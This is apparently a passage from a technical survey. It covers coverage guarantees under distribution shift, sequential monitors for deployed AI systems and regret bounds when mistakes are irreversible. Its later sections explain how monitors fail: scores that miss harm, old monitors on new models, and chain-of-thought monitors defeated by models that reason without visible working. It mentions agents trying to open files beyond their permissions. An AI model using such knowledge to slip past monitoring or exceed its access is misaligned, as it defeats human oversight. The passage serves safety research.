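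A more direct reply to the objection is to change the measure. Liang and colleagues take the probability that the set covers the next answer, given everything observed so far, and record its distance from 1 − α at each step:

regret = Σ E |P(Y_t ∈ C_t | past) − (1 − α)|.

They call the sum regret because the benchmark is a predictor with exactly the right coverage every time. Every distance counts as positive, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. In each cycle of ten, the uninformative predictor is off by 0.1 nine times and by 0.9 once, so its regret keeps growing by an average of 0.18 per prediction. If regret grows more slowly than T, the long-run average coverage is also correct, but the converse is false.

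This stronger measure again requires assumptions about the data. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves that no method with bounded sets can keep the miss probability below α at every step if the data may shift in unknown ways. The method has to fix its set before the answer appears, and a new distribution can put almost all of its probability outside any bounded set, so only a set containing every number is safe. Fang therefore controls the average of these conditional miss probabilities, either since the start or over a moving window. With high probability, the average stays below α at all times, however the data shift. In exchange, the method sometimes abstains by issuing the set containing every number, and windows of fixed length permanently lose some efficiency.

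Liang and colleagues instead assume that the observations are independent, though their distribution may change at unknown times and by unknown amounts. ACI's guarantee holds without this assumption.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Under independence, the best achievable regret depends on whether the score distribution changes abruptly or gradually. With N abrupt changes and a stable distribution between them, Liang and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √((N + 1)T). Under gradual drift, its regret is of order √T + V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total drift, the sum of the distances between consecutive score distributions. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that the score falls below any given value, which is never more than the total variation distance. Liang and colleagues proved that no method based on score thresholds can improve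 on these rates in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

The table works out these orders for 10,000 observations, leaving out the constants and logarithms.

| Change over 10,000 observations | Order of regret | Average gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 points |
| One abrupt change | 141 | 1.4 points |
| Nine abrupt changes | 316 | 3.2 points |
| 99 abrupt changes | 1,000 | 10 points |
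| Gradual drift, V = 0.1 | 315 | 3.2 points |
| Gradual drift, V = 1 | 564 | 5.6 points |

A single jump can contribute at most 1 to V. So for the same total amount of change, one jump weakens the guarantee about a quarter as much as a slow drift does. This is surprising because in the earlier results on weighted conformal prediction, a complete jump removed the guarantee, while a slow drift of the same size lowered it by one percentage point.

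Gradual drift and abrupt changes lead to different errors because they differ in how much old data remains useful. A developer who estimates the threshold from the latest w observations makes a random error of order 1/√w. If drift of total size V is spread evenly over T observations, using older data adds an error of about wV/T. These errors balance when w = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then (V/T)^(1/3). For T = 10,000 and V = 1, the best window holds about 464 observations and the error is about 4.6 percentage points at every step. After an abrupt change, the distribution is stable again, so the developer can discard the old data once and then collect a growing pool of relevant cases. N changes divide the sequence into N + 1 stable stretches. If these are equally long, each adds about √(T/(N + 1)) to the cumulative error, for a total of about √((N + 1)T).

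The weighted method's guarantee averages over random calibration data, so it leaves out the noise from a short memory. Regret includes that noise, which never goes away under drift. But because regret is summed over time, it is a poor measure of the worst moment. A total of 141 is compatible with a stretch just after the jump in which every set misses. Constant drift does more harm than a jump if harms simply add up, but the jump is worse if a short run of misses is enough to cause a disaster, and the regret rate gives no protection against that.

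The constants matter as well. Liang and colleagues' algorithm holds the threshold fixed over blocks that triple in length, starting with 3 observations, and recomputes it from the previous block. Within a block, it starts over if the misses in any recent stretch differ too much from the expected number. Their proof uses a trigger of 24√(log 4τ), where τ is the time at which the block began. If there has been no earlier restart, one block begins at observation 9,841. With a 10% target, a restart in that block requires about 7,500 consecutive misses. A developer can choose a more sensitive trigger, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

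These rates also assume that the developer fixed the score functions using separate data. If the model keeps learning from the same stream, Liang and colleagues add two smoothness assumptions. The conditional distribution function of the answer must be Lipschitz with constant L₁. The learning algorithm must also be stable, meaning that replacing one of m training examples shifts any prediction by at most L₂/m. The data may still change abruptly, and the bound for that case becomes √((N + L + 1)T), where L = L₁L₂.

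### What a strict average costs on stable data

An operator rarely knows whether the data are stable, and may enforce the long-run average as a precaution. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when this precaution has no downside. They require the observed miss rate to stay within κ · T^(−β) of the target at every time T, on any data sequence. A larger β makes the requirement stricter. They then suppose that the data are independent draws from one distribution and compare the method with an ideal predictor whose coverage is always exactly 1 − α. They measure the difference by the expected number of times that exactly one of the two prediction sets contains the true answer.

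The smallest possible cost is of order √T for β up to 1/2, the same as with no long-run requirement, and of order T^β for larger β. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 100 for any β up to 0.5 and 631 for β = 0.7.

The transition comes from random variation in the number of misses. A perfect predictor with a 10% miss rate has about 1,000 misses in 10,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of 30. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the requirement allows a deviation of 315 misses, so it almost never matters. With β = 0.7, it allows only eight, so a method that was already right has to keep changing its sets to cancel random fluctuations. ACI with a constant step corresponds to β = 1, since its excess never passes a fixed number such as 21. On stable data, its output differs from the ideal predictor's on a constant share of predictions, however long it runs.

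Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the next outcome could break the limit. They issue the all-inclusive set if a miss would take the count too high, and an empty set if a success would take it too low. ACI with shrinking steps can satisfy the same requirement, but its rate is of order T^((1 + β)/2), or about 1,000 instead of 100 at β = 0.5 and T = 10,000. Simulations with 250,000 predictions each, repeated 500 times, agreed with these rates.

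A safety team would want to limit only excess misses, because it has no use for deliberate ones. When too many and too few misses have separate limits, the looser limit determines the rate. A strict cap on misses alone therefore leaves the rate at order √T, because the method can be slightly cautious.

Under the strictest such cap, the number of misses never exceeds α times the number of predictions made so far. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) motivates it with factory inspections in which every overlooked fault needs an immediate repair and the budget grows by one repair per ten parts. At α = 0.1, the first nine sets must contain every possible answer, because one miss would exceed the cap. The cap can hold on any data because a set can always include every answer, but the sets are larger on average than they would otherwise need to be.

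Liu calculated this extra size for stable data whose distribution the developer knows. Under regularity conditions on how set size varies with coverage, the smallest total excess is of order log T if the developer cares only about a known end date, T^(1/3) if the expected excess has to stay low at every date, and √T if the developer cares about the worst moment in hindsight. Even this cap allows clusters of misses. After 144 successes and no misses, a system can miss sixteen times in a row without its overall miss rate ever exceeding 10%.

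### Sixteen adversarial orderings

A chatbot can't give an answer that covers every possibility, so the cautious option is to withhold its reply. Khosravi and Huo tested this kind of control on language models whose answers a program can check. The operator sets a limit on the share of wrong answers among those released, and a stream counts as a violation if that share exceeds the limit at any point. To simulate hostile shifts, they sorted test questions by the model's confidence and rearranged them in sixteen settings, twelve with medical exam questions and four with grade-school mathematics. Each setting had ten streams. The table gives the results for five of the ten methods they tested.

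| Method | Settings with a violation (of 16) | Streams with a violation (of 160) | Settings with no answer released (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 12 | 99 | 0 |
| ACI | 15 | 135 | 0 |
| Release every answer | 16 | 160 | 0 |

ACI broke the limit in almost every setting. This is consistent with its theorem, which covers the long-run average and allows early excesses. An operator who needs the limit to hold at every moment therefore can't rely on that average.

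Khosravi and Huo's own method, Conformal Selective Acting, was the only one of the ten without a violation. It accumulates evidence separately for each of fifteen confidence thresholds and releases answers only under thresholds that have passed a statistical test. In nine of the sixteen settings, no threshold ever passed and the system released nothing. The paper's abstract describes the method as the only one that stayed within the limit and avoided refusing everywhere, but the results for these orderings support only the claim about staying within the limit. Because a system that never answers would also have had zero violations, the better evidence for the method is the seven settings in which it released answers and stayed within the limit.

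Without hostile reordering, it released far more answers, between 29% and 72% across the eight benchmarks in the main comparison, again with no violations. Conformal risk control released no answers on six of the eight.

The theorem behind the method gives a weaker guarantee than this record suggests. With high probability, and at all times simultaneously, the error rate among N released answers is at most α plus a term of order 1/√N plus an allowance for drift. The operator has to choose this allowance without knowing how large the next jump will be, and the theorem applies only if the allowance is at least as large as the actual drift within each period between restarts. The proof also requires that admitting less confident answers never lowers the error rate.

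## Monitoring a deployed system: false alarms, detection delay and what the monitor can see

An operator who can't predict the next jump can still watch for it. A monitor checks a deployed system's results as they come in and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the risk has passed an agreed limit. Its users care about the chance of a false alarm and the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a harmful change and the alarm. Statisticians can bound the chance of a false alarm while assuming almost nothing about how the system changes, but to bound the delay they have to assume that the change is large enough to detect.

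### Betting that the risk is too high

Suppose an operator accepts harmful replies in at most 1% of a chatbot's conversations, and a reviewer checks a random sample. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each verdict, bets that the harm rate is above 1%. A harmful reply multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 · 5 + 0.99 · (0.95/0.99) = 1, so on average the gambler breaks even at that rate and loses at any lower one.

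The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. For δ = 1% the threshold is 100, so three harmful replies in a row at the start would trigger the alarm by raising wealth to 5³ = 125.

Ville's inequality (1939) states that if no bet is favourable, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, expected wealth still never exceeds 1. But if the gambler reaches that threshold with probability P, expected wealth is at least P · (1/δ), so P can't be larger than δ. The bound is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the wealth after every review. It holds however the harm rate varies below 1%, whether gradually or in jumps, and even if the gambler changes the size of the bets in response to past results.

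Ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee when someone repeats them as new data arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of stable data and recomputed a textbook confidence bound after each observation. The bound was supposed to be wrong 10% of the time, and it met that target when they checked it once. When they checked it after every observation, the share of sequences with at least one error soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the planned checks restores the guarantee, but the resulting bound was looser than one based on betting.

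Podkopaev and Ramdas's own monitor compares an upper confidence bound on the system's risk before deployment, computed from a labelled sample, with a lower confidence bound on its average risk since deployment. The alarm sounds when the second bound exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. The loss has to be bounded and the cases independent, but the distribution may drift. In one simulation with a tolerance of five percentage points, they changed the mix of cases after every 200, and the monitor consistently detected the rise in risk.

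### How large a change has to be

The bet in the chatbot example works well if the harm rate jumps to 5%. The logarithm of wealth then grows by an average of 0.041 per review and has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6, so the alarm takes about 112 reviews. The bet breaks even at a harm rate of 2.5%, so if the rate only doubles to 2%, wealth shrinks on average and the alarm may never sound.

A gambler who knew that the new rate would be 2% could bet less on each review and raise the alarm after about 1,180. In general, if the limit is θ and the true rate is p, the best fixed bet has an expected delay of about

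ln(1/δ) / [p · ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ))].

The denominator is the relative entropy between the two rates, which measures how much evidence one review provides on average. For small changes, the denominator is proportional to (p − θ)², so halving the excess risk roughly quadruples the delay. At a harm rate of 1.1%, the alarm takes about 94,000 reviews. Because the excess can be arbitrarily small, no finite bound on the delay holds for every harmful change.

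In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay also depends inversely on how much the shift raises the deployed model's expected loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate delay for a model that errs half the time. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the best setting of the formula gives a delay of about 150 labelled cases if the model's error rate is eight percentage points above the allowed limit, and about 560 if it is four points above.

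### Harm done before the alarm

Delay is measured in observations, but an operator wants to know how much harm occurs before the alarm. The table gives the approximate delay for several changes in the rate of harmful replies, and the number of harmful replies by then beyond the 1% that the operator accepts. It assumes that the reviewer sees one conversation in 100, and that an ideal gambler knows how the rate will change and starts betting when it does. Even this gambler's actual delays would be somewhat longer, because wealth moves in steps and overshoots the threshold.

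| Change in the harm rate | Reviews before the alarm | Extra harmful replies by then |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from 1% to 2% | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Jump from 1% to 5% | 112 | 450 |
| Jump from 1% to 10% | 32 | 290 |
| Steady rise from 1% to 5% over 1,000 reviews | 635 | 810 |
| Steady rise from 1% to 5% over 10,000 reviews | 2,770 | 1,530 |

The largest jump does the least total harm before the alarm because harm grows in proportion to the excess risk, while evidence grows faster, roughly with the square of the excess when it is small. A slow drift is worse than a jump to the same level because the system spends a long time at rates that are harmful but hard to tell apart from 1%. In the last row, the rate has reached only 2.1% when the alarm sounds.

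So, as with regret, drift does more damage than a jump if harms are similar in size and the total damage is their sum. But the monitor provides no guarantee about the next case, and it doesn't protect the first few thousand users after a jump to 10%.

### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale bets on ranks instead of failures. The monitor scores how strange each new case is and computes a conformal p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If the cases are exchangeable (equally likely in any order), every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a multiplier of 1 + ε(p − 0.5) is fair. With ε = −1, a very strange case with p = 0.02 multiplies wealth by 1.48, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

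Such a monitor reacts to any change in the scores, even a welcome one. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, showed this with medical spending data in which the mix of patients changed after 500 cases. The prediction intervals covered the true answer more often than before, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH did not. It reweights old cases by an estimate of how much more or less common such cases have become, and tests only for changes that the reweighting doesn't explain. On image data, it raised no alarm when a minority of images had slightly altered brightness, but did when 70% had severely altered brightness.

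Prinster and colleagues also compared detection speeds after a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. They set the probability of a false alarm at 1% and ran each test 200 times. WATCH detected the change after an average of 116 observations on the medical spending data, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking took 537, 603 and 803. The gap was much smaller when the guarantee instead allowed both methods a false alarm every 20,000 observations on average. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and risk tracking took 111, 154 and 193.

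The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out a condition that its main theorem, and therefore its false-alarm bound, needs. The condition is that once the collection of past cases is known, their order carries no further information about the next one. Prinster and colleagues show with a three-observation counterexample that the p-values can depend on each other without it. The condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results stand.

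### After 4,000 normal samples

A real monitor starts betting at deployment and loses wealth while the harm rate is normal. In the chatbot example, the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.025 per review at the normal 1% rate, or by 99 over 4,000 reviews. If the harm rate then jumps to 5%, the monitor must first recover that loss, so the alarm takes about 2,500 reviews instead of the 112 it would take if betting started at the jump.

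In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured this effect on an existing method, the conditional conformal test martingale. The method ranks new scores against a fixed reference set so that scores from after a shift don't enter the comparison group and make later ones look normal. In their simulation, the scores followed a bell curve whose mean shifted abruptly by one standard deviation. Over 100 runs for each setting, the median detection delay was 24 rounds when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 pre-shift samples. The method already had a warm-up period and a rule against small bets to limit such losses.

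Liu and colleagues' remedy is to divide the starting wealth among an endless series of gamblers, one for each round, who don't bet until their turn. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing but has only a small share of the money. For round 4,001 that share is about 2.5 millionths, a loss of 12.9 on the logarithmic scale, compared with the 99 above. In the chatbot example, the alarm would take about 420 reviews if that gambler also knew the best bet. In Liu and colleagues' test on photographs, where corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones, the method's median delay was 51 rounds, compared with 245 for the older method.

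The delay must grow somewhat over time if the chance of ever raising a false alarm has to stay below α. Liu and colleagues proved that the evidence needed to detect a shift around time t must then grow like ln(t/α), even for a monitor that knows both distributions. At α = 1%, ln(t/α) is 11.5 after 1,000 rounds and 18.4 after a million, so the increase is modest. An operator can avoid this growth by setting only a minimum average time between false alarms, but a false alarm is then certain to happen eventually.

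The theorem on delay describes this growth better than it predicts actual waiting times. For the simulated shift after 4,000 normal samples, its bound is about 16,000 rounds (assuming 95% confidence in the reference set), while the new method detected 90% of such shifts within 72 rounds. The theorem also covers only shifts that move the average score's percentile by more than 4.3 points with 1,000 reference scores, or by more than 13.6 points with 100.

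Long quiet periods cause a different problem for risk tracking, which monitors the average risk since deployment. Suppose the normal risk is 5%, the tolerance is five percentage points above that, and the risk jumps to 30% after 4,000 normal cases. The average stays below the 10% limit for the next 1,000 cases, so even a monitor that knew the exact risk would not raise an alarm during that time. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a fix that starts a new test at every time point, but it provides only the weaker guarantee on the time between false alarms.

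### Late and missing labels

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer's verdict arrives immediately. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, of which the reviewer sees 100, and the harm rate jumps to 5%. The 112 reviews needed to raise the alarm take just over a day, during which there are about 450 extra harmful replies. If each verdict takes two weeks, there are another 5,600 before the alarm. Late labels don't weaken the false-alarm bound, so an operator who checks only that bound won't notice the difference.

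Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the need for labels. At each step, their monitor received one case with a true label and fifteen without. A second model predicted the missing labels, and the monitor used the true ones to estimate and subtract the bias in those predictions. The resulting risk estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a good second model makes it more precise.

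In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised it at about step 800. Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and introduced questions that were too hard for it from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530. Using GPT-4.1 to guess the labels moved the alarm to about step 450. These gains are real but modest. With sixteen questions per step, an alarm at step 500 means that the model had answered about 3,500 questions since its risk passed the limit, even though they had accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm to speed up detection.

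They also tested a monitor that uses a proxy for harm, such as the model's own uncertainty, instead of labels from deployment. It never raised an alarm during the image test. Its guarantee assumes that the rate at which the proxy flags harmless cases doesn't rise above its calibration level by more than the rate at which it misses harmful ones. Nobody can check this without labels. The assumption protects only against false alarms. If the proxy starts missing most of the harm, the assumption becomes easier to satisfy, even though the monitor stops raising alarms.

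### When the score does not follow the harm

A monitor can have plenty of timely data and still track the wrong quantity. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, overlaid with a zigzag or moved to another position. The moved digits look the least damaged to a person, but only they consistently raised the network's error rate by more than ten percentage points. A score based on how damaged an image looks would have raised alarms for the wrong changes.

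A monitor that sees only inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers if the inputs themselves look the same. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the hospital may see the same kinds of patients as before, but the old predictions are now wrong. In their experiments, an inputs-only martingale stayed low after such changes. WATCH runs one of these martingales beside its main one to help diagnose alarms. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relation between inputs and answers has changed, while alarms from both suggest that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work.

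Liu and colleagues state the same limitation for their own method, whose power depends on whether a fixed score reveals the shift. The operator needs a lower bound on how much the score moves for a given rise in harm. Lipschitz conditions supply only upper bounds, so even a score that never changes, and therefore detects nothing, satisfies them with a constant of zero.

### When a few failures are too many

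Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Suppose an operator accepts one catastrophe in ten million uses, and the rate rises tenfold to one in a million. Even if every use gets an immediate and correct label, the ideal gambler at δ = 1% needs about 3.3 million uses to raise the alarm, and about three catastrophes happen in that time. Doubling the number of reviewers would not shorten the wait, because every use already has a label and the evidence consists of the catastrophes themselves.

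The operator can watch for near misses instead, such as an agent's attempts to open files it has no permission to read. These are more common than catastrophes, so evidence about them accumulates faster. This works only if near misses become more frequent before serious failures do, and early enough for someone to respond. Near misses would probably increase first in a system that gradually becomes more careless, but they would not in one that acquires a new ability between two updates and uses it successfully the first time.

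### An old monitor on a new model

The monitors above define normal behaviour from one system, but developers replace models while keeping the monitoring tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. Developers who validate a monitor on one model and use it on the next assume that monitorability changes little between versions.

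Suppose an automated monitor flags 90% of a model's harmful conversations and no harmless ones. If 1% of conversations are harmful, it flags 0.9% of the total. The next model is harmful in 3% of conversations, but the monitor flags only 30% of those, so it again flags 0.9% of the total. A betting test applied to the flags would detect no change, even though the share of harmful conversations has tripled, and the bound on false alarms would still hold.

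Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, are particularly exposed to this problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends such monitoring but warns that it may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. If a model can complete a task without writing out the steps, the text may leave out the part a monitor needs.

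Models' ability to reason without writing out their working seemed to grow steadily for several years. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers fourteen models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, the newest models could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take a person about three minutes, and that time had doubled roughly every year. A developer who trusted that trend could plan when to revalidate a monitor. But in December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* along with the finding that the ability to reason without visible working had risen sharply in one model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that monitoring depends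 on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that base models which predict text better also reason better without written steps. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. This loss of monitorability would come from the same progress that developers are trying to achieve. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, so the results don't show how much less effective a particular monitor will become.

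The direct test is to measure the monitor's catch rate again on each new model, which requires harmful cases from that model. At a harm rate of 1%, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 harmful ones, and 100 cases are only enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Developers can avoid most of that reading by producing harmful cases deliberately, but then they have to assume that the monitor catches naturally occurring cases about as often as the ones they produced.

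The developer must also choose a baseline for each release. Risk tracking with a tolerance of one percentage point allows a model whose risk was 1% at release to reach 2%. If the developer measures a new baseline for every version, the next model can start at 2% and reach 3%, and after ten versions the risk can be 11% without ever justifying an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also works with a fixed limit on the risk itself. A fixed limit prevents this gradual rise but may force the developer to withhold a new model that is only slightly worse than the last.

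## Regret bounds and mistakes that cannot be undone

Unlike a monitor, which can only report that a system has become too risky, a system that keeps learning can correct itself. Regret bounds limit its regret as it learns, which is the gap between its total loss and that of a comparison policy, usually the best single policy in hindsight. The classic bounds hold for any sequence of data, however abruptly it changes, but they assume that the learner can recover from every mistake. Researchers who drop that assumption have had to give the learner a mentor and assume either smoothness or that the learner's set of hypotheses contains the truth.

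### Exponential weights

Suppose ten forecasters, called experts, advise a learner for 10,000 rounds. After each round, the learner sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The exponential-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, starts every expert at a weight of 1. In each round, it picks an expert at random with probability proportional to weight and follows that expert's advice. It then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round and η is the learning rate. At η = 0.043, a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 4%.

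Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Online Learning* prove that with N experts, T rounds and the best choice of η, regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

For N = 10 and T = 10,000, the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. If the best expert's losses add up to 500, the learner's expected total loss is at most about 607.

The proof follows the total weight W of all experts. In each round, ln W falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus a correction of η²/8. If L is the learner's total expected loss, then ln W is at most ln N − ηL + η²T/8 at the end. But W can't be smaller than the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Combining the two gives

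L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and in the example each is about 54.

This argument holds even if the losses jump in every round and an adversary chooses them, so it has no hidden assumption of gradual change. Gradual change does help a learner that can exploit it. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) gives a bound that replaces T with the total change in the losses from round to round. If no expert's loss changes by more than 0.01 between rounds, the regret bound falls tenfold, ignoring constant factors.

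The learner has to be unpredictable. The lecture notes give the example of two experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1. If the learner follows a fixed rule, an adversary can work out its next prediction and make the opposite one correct. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner is then wrong every time, while the better expert is wrong at most 5,000 times. If the learner instead uses exponential weights to pick an expert at random, and the adversary knows the weights but not the pick, the regret is at most 59. Setting the learning rate η requires knowing the number of rounds T, but *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that a learning rate that shrinks over time removes this requirement. The bound for N experts is then √(T ln N), or 152 for ten experts.

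### Bounded losses and recoverable mistakes

The bound assumes that losses have a known maximum. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses up to any fixed size M. With the best learning rate, the regret bound is then M√(T ln N / 2), so in the example the learner's total loss may exceed the best expert's by 107 times the worst possible loss. A factory can budget for that if the worst loss is a spoiled batch of parts, but if it is a fatal accident, the learner could cause 107 more of them than the best expert and still be within the bound.

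A less visible assumption is that mistakes leave the future unchanged. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example where this fails. An agent receives a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a state where the reward is always 0, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

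Standard regret does not capture this failure because it evaluates the comparison policy in the situations that the learner actually reached. Once the agent is in the trap, every policy earns 0, so the agent's regret stops growing. The agent can lose nearly all of 10,000 possible rewards and still have a regret of about 1. According to Kosoy, algorithms with low regret in this sense for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

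### Competing with a policy that changes

The classic bound compares the learner with a policy that never changes. Suppose that, over 10,000 rounds, one expert is always right for the first 5,000 and always wrong afterwards, while another is wrong first and then right. Each has a total loss of 5,000, so a learner that is wrong half the time has zero regret. The guarantee holds despite the switch, but it only compares the learner with two policies that perform badly over the full run.

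A learner can instead compete with sequences of experts, for example "follow expert 3 until round 4,000, then expert 7". The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) devotes a chapter to such changing comparators. The proof above already gives a bound, because it works for any kind of expert. We can count every sequence with at most S switches as one expert, so that N becomes the number of such sequences. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and nine switches, there are about 10⁴⁰ of them, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number.

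| Switches allowed in 10,000 rounds | Regret bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 262 | 0.026 |
| 9 | 679 | 0.068 |
| 99 | 1,965 | 0.20 |
| 999 | 5,216 | 0.52 |

Nobody can store 10⁴⁰ weights, and *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) is part of a literature on following switching experts with a reasonable amount of computation. These methods don't remove the regret that comes from switching. With a switch every ten rounds, the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing between two answers.

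If the best expert changes gradually, it is more natural to limit total variation than the number of switches. Let V be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any expert's loss since the previous round. One simple strategy restarts exponential weights every B rounds. In any round, the expert that was best at the start of the block trails the current best by at most twice the variation within that block, so ignoring changes inside blocks adds at most 2BV to the total regret. With V = 1 and 50 blocks of 200 rounds, the regret bound is 759 for learning within blocks plus 400 for the ignored changes, or 1,159. Choosing the best B gives regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the same as for coverage under gradual drift.

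A learner can do without an assumption about change only if its benchmark stays fixed. Suppose a coin flip in each round decides which of two experts is wrong. The best sequence of experts in hindsight never errs, but any learner is wrong half the time. A guarantee against a changing benchmark therefore needs a limit on V or S, which the learner usually cannot know in advance.

### A low average and a product of risks

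Even a small regret per round can be too much when a single failure cannot be undone. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round avoids catastrophe for 10,000 rounds with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. To keep the total risk over those rounds near 1%, the average risk per round must be about one in a million. The regret of 0.011 per round that exponential weights allows is more than 10,000 times larger.

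Running the algorithm for longer doesn't help. Its average regret shrinks like 1/√T, so its total regret over T rounds grows like √T. For the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero, the average excess risk has to shrink faster than 1/T. The goal therefore becomes subconstant regret, meaning total regret that goes to zero as the planned number of rounds increases. Sublinear regret is not enough, since it only requires the total to grow more slowly than T.

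Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this goal. In each round t, an agent sees a situation x_t, described by n numbers, and either takes an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows the right action according to a fixed policy π. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is

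R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t).

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent's regret is 0.02, the agent survives with probability 97%. This guarantee is only useful if the mentor is likely to survive, because any agent would have low regret relative to a mentor whose survival probability was close to zero.

The agent learns only by asking questions and never sees payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. An agent that always asked would have zero regret, so Plaut and colleagues also require the share of rounds in which it asks to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

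### Local generalization and its limits

An agent that sees each exact situation only once can't learn anything from a mentor unless advice carries over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this premise local generalization. For some constant L and all situations x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Both payoffs are for situation x, one for the mentor's action there and the other for the action the mentor would have taken in x′. The condition therefore lets the general level of danger jump between neighbouring situations, as long as the mentor's action for one is nearly as safe in the other as the mentor's own action there. If the payoffs are Lipschitz and the mentor always acts optimally, local generalization follows, with a constant at most twice the payoffs' Lipschitz constant.

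This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The result holds even if situations are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

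The proof divides the interval into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a separate coin flip decides which. The wrong action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises with slope L towards the middle. The correct action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating the condition. Because the coin flips are independent, advice about one section is useless in all the others.

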